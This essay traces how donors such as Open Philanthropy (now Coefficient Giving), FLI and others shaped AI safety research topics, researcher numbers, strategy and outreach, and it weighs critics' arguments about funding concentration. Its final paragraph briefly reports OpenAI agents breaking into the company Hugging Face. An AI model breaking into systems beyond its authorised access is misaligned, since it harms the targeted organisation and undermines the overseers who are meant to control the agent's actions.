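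Some of the most successful topics grew with little help from donors. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network, went from about 34 papers in 2020 to 657 in 2025, but the *Genealogy* found only $1.04 million in grants specifically for it. The true amount must be higher, because many grants cover several topics and companies do much of this work. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, went from 25 papers in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. AI companies use it to make their products more helpful, so they would have paid for it even if no donor had worried about catastrophe.

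Research areas that donors favoured did not always prosper either. Open Philanthropy's largest grant to a university in this period went to CHAI, which specialised in teaching machines what people value, and in January 2021 it more than doubled CHAI's yearly funding. According to the *Genealogy*, notable new events in that area had stopped by 2021, although researchers continued to publish papers about it.

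There is a stronger case that donors increased the number of researchers. *Building the field of AI safety* attributes some of the field's growth to advanced language models, but argues that the field would have grown much less without deliberate field-building. It cites a survey in which Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) asked several hundred people in the field how they chose their path. More than 60% named a specific field-building project as one of the most important factors.

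The survey covers only people who joined the field, so it can't show how many others took the same courses and left. The field's largest funder also asked the questions, which might have encouraged respondents to speak well of the kind of project it funds. Even a researcher who owes her career to a summer fellowship may have chosen her topic because of what language models could do when she joined the field.

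### What happened to agent foundations

If any line of research ended for lack of donors, it was most likely agent foundations. Open Philanthropy had published an unfavourable review of MIRI's work on it, and the topic later faded. The *Genealogy* says abstract theory about agents stopped convincing donors once people were learning so much from experiments on language models.

MIRI's accounts do not fit this explanation very well. In 2016 and 2017, Open Philanthropy committed $4.25 million to MIRI, about a fifth of its AI safety funding apart from the OpenAI grant. It then committed more than $10 million to MIRI in 2019 and 2020. MIRI switched from technical research to communications and policy in 2024 but still had $15.2 million at the end of that year, so it could have afforded to continue the research for some time.

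A shortage of researchers is a better explanation. Hardly anyone outside MIRI worked on agent foundations, so a change of plan at MIRI could almost end the programme. Donors may have contributed indirectly to the shortage. Open Philanthropy wanted established machine-learning professors to lead the technical field and paid for centres where they could train students. Agent foundations had no comparable centre, and a graduate student who read the published reviews in 2016 would have had good reason to choose another topic. But the professors' opinions of the work would have discouraged students even if Open Philanthropy had never published them.

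### Strategy grew more slowly

AI strategy's share of the field's spending fell from 46% in 2014 to 23% in 2016, according to Farquhar's figures. Strategy spending still rose by 88%, but technical spending rose almost fivefold.

The main donors disagreed about strategy. FLI spent over a third of its first competition on policy, law, ethics and economics, and its largest award went to a policy centre. The Leverhulme grant also covered strategy. Open Philanthropy was more cautious because Karnofsky feared provoking a bad law. But strategy's share of funding had already fallen to 28% in 2015, before Open Philanthropy became a large donor. At that point it had only contributed to FLI, so Karnofsky's caution was probably not the main cause of the fall.

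Farquhar thought that the main problem was the supply of people. He suggested creating a doctoral or master's programme to train them.

Open Philanthropy's later behaviour supports his view. In 2019 it committed $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University in Washington, according to the *Genealogy*. This was more than all its AI commitments from 2015 to 2017 combined, including OpenAI. It would not have done this if it had a settled objection to policy research. But the centre studied security and technology more broadly, so the grant does not show that Open Philanthropy had come to favour campaigning for AI laws.

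Public interest also mattered. The *Genealogy* reports that annual grants for AI governance rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, though these figures evidently exclude the Georgetown grant. Nearly half of the increase came in 2023, the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### Why there was so little outreach

Farquhar found almost no separate spending on outreach before 2017. He blamed a fear, shared by all the organisations, of describing the risks in an unhelpful way. A shortage of experts is a weaker explanation for outreach than for research, because many more people can explain AI risk to the public than can do research on it.

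Karnofsky had the same fear. He wrote in 2016 that publicity had already contributed to exaggerated press coverage, which could lead to premature regulation. Researchers who opposed regulation might then refuse to discuss the risks. Anyone planning a public campaign who read this would have known not to expect much funding from Open Philanthropy.

This is probably the strongest evidence of a donor's influence on the field's priorities, but it is far from conclusive. The organisations may have been cautious for their own reasons, since they wanted the respect of computer scientists, who were tired of pictures of killer robots. Musk, by contrast, often talked about the danger. The spending figures also leave out a good deal of outreach. Farquhar noted that FHI and MIRI did plenty as part of their other work, and that *Superintelligence* could count as an example.

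The technical emphasis was also older than the large grants. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace it to the field's origins among intellectuals and researchers. Climate change and animal welfare, by contrast, were social causes early on, so the public could join a protest or eat less meat. If AI risk is mainly a problem in computer science, there is nothing most people can do about it. Campos and Schiff think the field missed some useful tactics as a result. Animal welfare campaigners, for example, got companies to change by threatening their reputations while negotiating with their staff.

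The preference for quiet work lasted. Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI who later made AI grants at Open Philanthropy, argued under the username lukeprog that most concrete progress comes from dozens of people working for years behind the scenes. He gave export controls on chips and the companies' safety policies as examples. He thought public argument was only a small part of what is needed, though it may be a necessary part. Some advocates of stopping AI development have concluded that Open Philanthropy would not fund people who threatened the AI companies. A funder who shared Muehlhauser's view would make the same pattern of grants without any wish to protect the companies, so the pattern alone can't establish the motive.

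### Did large donors drive others away?

There is little sign that Open Philanthropy's funding displaced other donors in these years. Thiel appears to have stopped giving in 2015, before Open Philanthropy had made AI a major priority, and Musk turned to OpenAI. MIRI's other donors gave more after Open Philanthropy's first grant than before, although rising cryptocurrency prices explain much of this. Open Philanthropy also aimed to supply only about half of MIRI's budget, which left the rest for other donors to fund.

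One donor, FLI, limited its second competition to artificial general intelligence because of what others were doing. Having several donors is useful because when one covers a subject, another can move to a subject that nobody is funding.

### What interviews and histories add

Taillandier and colleagues combined three studies of effective altruism, on tropical diseases, meat grown from cells, and AI safety. For the AI safety study, Taillandier had used archives and 46 interviews from 2016 to 2021 with people in effective altruism, existential-risk research and transhumanism (the movement to enhance humans through technology). She met them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Oxford, Cambridge and London, and did another 15 interviews on AI safety for the joint paper.

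The interviews suggest that ordinary research funding discouraged people from working on AI safety. A computer science professor said that perhaps a better person would spend more time on it, but "if I did, I would stop getting funding", which would mean supporting fewer students. A graduate student said he had doubted the arguments because they conflicted with what he knew about machine learning. He changed his mind because of population ethics, which led him to give more weight to people who might live in the future. Some researchers therefore chose safety for moral reasons that the donors shared.

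Agreement within the field is harder to attribute to donors if people join because they already believe that preventing extinction is extremely important, since they will tend to agree with a donor who believes it too. Some disagreement inside the movement did come up in the interviews. A researcher at Open Philanthropy described "a little bit of a disconnect" between the movement's leaders, who had become more interested in existential risk, and other members.

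In work on tropical diseases, donors from effective altruism mostly paid to expand existing treatments, and scientists could challenge the donors' rankings. In AI safety, the donors' main problem was creating academic expertise in the first place, which gave them more room to shape the subject. However, the paper does not report how many interviewees had changed topic to win a grant, and most of the people it quotes were already close to the movement.

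*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) examines how people in the field form and pass on their beliefs. It covers four kinds of activity: web forums and careers advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. It argues that these sustain a single "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. For example, a student might read *Superintelligence* in a university club, take careers advice from the same movement, join an AI company, and then read safety papers on the movement's forums.

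Money affects research topics most directly in prize competitions, because the sponsor sets the question before anyone starts work. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Ahmed and colleagues found that the field relied heavily on trust and reputation, and that there was a risk everyone would think alike. Their study describes a community that had grown enormously since 2017 and had recently received large grants from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund, so its findings may not apply to the few dozen people who worked on AI safety in 2015.

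Campos and Schiff give donors a larger role. In their history, based on published sources, power shifted away from MIRI and towards Amodei, Christiano and Karnofsky in 2015 and 2016. These three were less pessimistic than MIRI about making AI safe and expected more gradual progress, so they saw more value in experiments and in working with companies. Open Philanthropy's money then let it "express its strategic preferences and ideology" in many places at once.

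The shift is real and the three men were influential, but Amodei and Christiano were productive researchers with jobs at leading laboratories, so their ideas might have spread without Karnofsky's grants. Campos and Schiff also treat the $1 billion pledge to OpenAI as money donated, which makes the change in 2015 look far larger than it was. They say the subject needs more historical research and interviews.

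### The critics

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, founded an independent institute after leaving Google in a dispute over her research. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022), she argued that the ideology of effective altruism was driving the AI research agenda towards the wrong goals and creating a race to build harmful systems.

People who worried about AI helped both of the laboratories that were most openly trying to build it. Open Philanthropy's disputed $30 million grant to OpenAI made up 59% of everything it committed to AI from 2015 to 2017. Campos and Schiff write that Yudkowsky had earlier introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel, who was then MIRI's lead donor and became DeepMind's first investor.

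The charge that donors encouraged a race to build AI is weaker for the rest of the field. MIRI, CSER and CHAI were not building commercial AI systems, and Google was spending far more on AI than all these donors together. The donors may have sped up work at particular laboratories, but technology companies would probably have raced each other without them.

In 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued more broadly that the ambition to build artificial general intelligence goes back to twentieth-century eugenics through a group of related movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that the long-term future should be a top moral priority). They also argued that engineers should build systems for specific tasks, because they can't properly test a machine that is supposed to do everything.

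The point about testing does not depend on the history. Their argument explains why rich people from Silicon Valley took an interest in superintelligence better than it explains which projects those donors chose. For instance, it does little to explain why Open Philanthropy preferred Russell's machine learning to MIRI's logic. The Leverhulme Trust and the European Research Council, which do not belong to any of these movements, also funded some of the same people.

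Introducing a journal issue on AI and power, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf wrote that the wealth and ideology of a small group of industrialists appeared to limit what computer scientists could publish (quoted in Hendrix 2024, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*). On this view, moving a researcher from a foundation's grant to a company's payroll would limit their publishing further.

### Cremer and Kemp

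Carla Zoe Cremer was working at FHI and Luke Kemp at CSER when they released a paper criticising existential-risk research in 2021. They argued that the field's dominant approach mixed the study of extinction with moral views that few people outside the field hold, including transhumanism and longtermism. They wanted more disciplines involved, clearer methods and more democratic decisions about risks that affect everybody.

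Cremer and Kemp said their paper went through 28 versions and had more than 20 reviewers, about half of whom they chose because they expected scepticism. They said that some people, often senior scholars, tried to stop them from publishing, mainly because the paper might offend funders. Others worried that the two and their institutes would lose money from donors in effective altruism. Cremer and Kemp said they did not know whether these fears were justified.

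A young researcher who fears that criticising Open Philanthropy's assumptions will end her career may write about something else, even if Open Philanthropy would have been happy to fund her. But this evidence comes from two authors' experience with one paper, and the people who discouraged them have not given their side. It also does not show that the same thing happened in 2016.

William MacAskill, one of effective altruism's founders, replied that he was sorry about the pressure on them and would be excited to fund detailed criticism of the movement. The reply was generous, but critics would still depend for funding on people they had criticised. Cremer wanted to go further by breaking up the large funders, protecting whistleblowers and giving more people a say over grants.

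### The donors' defence

Supporters of the large donors can point out that few others would pay for this research. The professor's fear for his students' funding seems to confirm that ordinary grants were hard to get. This is a good defence of the donors' decision to fund the research, but it does not show that their preferences had little effect. If anything, researchers with no other source of funding have more reason to please the donor they have.

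The awards also paid for fairly varied work, including mathematical logic, inverse reinforcement learning, the law of autonomous weapons and research on how people should manage catastrophic risks of every kind. The recipients were less varied, since Bostrom, Price and Russell each led or helped lead more than one of the large projects.

Donors also sometimes funded work they doubted. The clearest example is Open Philanthropy's support for MIRI, which is evidence that researchers did not have to agree with their funder. But MIRI shared Open Philanthropy's basic view that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, and Karnofsky himself worried about an "echo chamber". A grant to a critic who thought the whole subject a distraction would have been stronger evidence.

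### Separate money for AI ethics

Critics like Gebru could approach other donors. In early 2017, a group that included the Knight Foundation, the Omidyar Network and Reid Hoffman committed $27 million to a fund for research on the ethics and governance of AI, with the MIT Media Lab as one of its two main host institutions. Farquhar mentioned the fund in his post for AI Impacts, but said its exact plans were still unspecified and did not include it in his forecast.

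The fund was about four times as large as everything the AI safety field spent in 2016, though recipients would spend the committed money over several years. Adding it to the narrowest total above would reduce Open Philanthropy's share from 48% to 30%. Whether one donor dominated therefore depends partly on which research counts as AI safety. Researchers who studied bias or surveillance had more foundations to choose from than those who studied extinction.

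AI ethics and AI safety later drifted apart. Campos and Schiff say that many people on the ethics side see extinction as a speculative distraction from the harm AI already does, while some on the safety side think such harm is trivial by comparison. Competition for money and attention has made the dispute worse. *Mind the Gap* analysed a network of over 6,000 papers and found that researchers in each field were connected mainly to others in the same field, and that the links between the two fields were fragile.

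Separate funders may have encouraged the split between the two groups of researchers, since neither needed the other's approval to get funding. But the groups also came from different disciplines and disagreed about what mattered. They split even though FLI's 2015 grant competition had included both kinds of work.

The split continues among donors. In October 2025 ten foundations, including Omidyar and the MacArthur Foundation, announced a coalition called Humanity AI, with $500 million over five years. *Closing the Gap*, by the blogger bradleclerc, says that none of the coalition's five areas mentions alignment or interpretability, and that the sum is about four times what Open Philanthropy spends on AI safety each year. That comparison sets five years of money against one. The coalition's average of $100 million a year is less than the $168 million that Coefficient Giving, in *We're Urgently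 Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, reports committing to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024.

### Dependence on few donors in 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving is still by far the largest private donor. Its $400 million made up 73% of the funding that the *AI safety funder bulletin* lists for 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $34 million to AI that year, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*.

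Coefficient Giving's share of the funding may fall in 2026. It expects to give around $1 billion to AI work from Good Ventures, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post by its staff. That would be a little over half of the $1.8 billion forecast in the bulletin for all funders. But Coefficient Giving also expects to direct money from dozens of the other donors, so the number of people who choose the grants will grow more slowly than the number who pay for them.

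The *Genealogy* says that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, and its entries for national institutes and agencies come to roughly $340 million. But if the bulletin is right, Coefficient Giving's grants for 2025 alone were larger than this. A researcher in Britain or Canada now has a serious alternative to philanthropic funding, although public institutes have their own priorities, and the British one has moved towards security.

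Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, suggests that whether another funder could replace a group's main donor is a better test of dependence than any percentage. He thinks that often no other funder could. He has sat in strategy meetings where people asked "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?", a kind of influence that lists of grants can't show. Lewars runs a firm that advises donors, and he admits he would benefit if they spread their money around.

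He also gives the main arguments against his proposal. New foundations might hire the same few grantmakers and reach the same conclusions, and two donors might fund the same project by mistake. More funders also make it more likely that one will back something dangerous that all the others have rejected. He thinks a few large foundations that share information could avoid the worst of these problems. This seems a reasonable compromise, but foundations that share too much might come to agree about everything.

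In October 2025 Coefficient Giving published *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, which said new donors could help build a more effective coalition. It is also choosing topics more actively. Its staff say they have closed an open call for proposals to spend more time looking for gaps in the field and recruiting people to fill them. They did so because good applications were not arriving for some of the work they considered most important. The change may well produce better projects, but it leaves less room for applicants with ideas the staff have not thought of.

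The next large donors may come from the AI companies. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees hold about $370 billion for philanthropy. Giving away a tenth each year would provide $37 billion for all causes. Most of this wealth is in shares of the two companies, and the forecast depends on both going public.

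These donors could end the field's reliance on Moskovitz and Tuna, but they would have a financial interest in some of the research. Redwood Research, which helped investigate the OpenAI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face in July, has a $36.6 million grant from Coefficient Giving. If a similar group relied on OpenAI shareholders, a report that embarrassed OpenAI could reduce the group's future funding.
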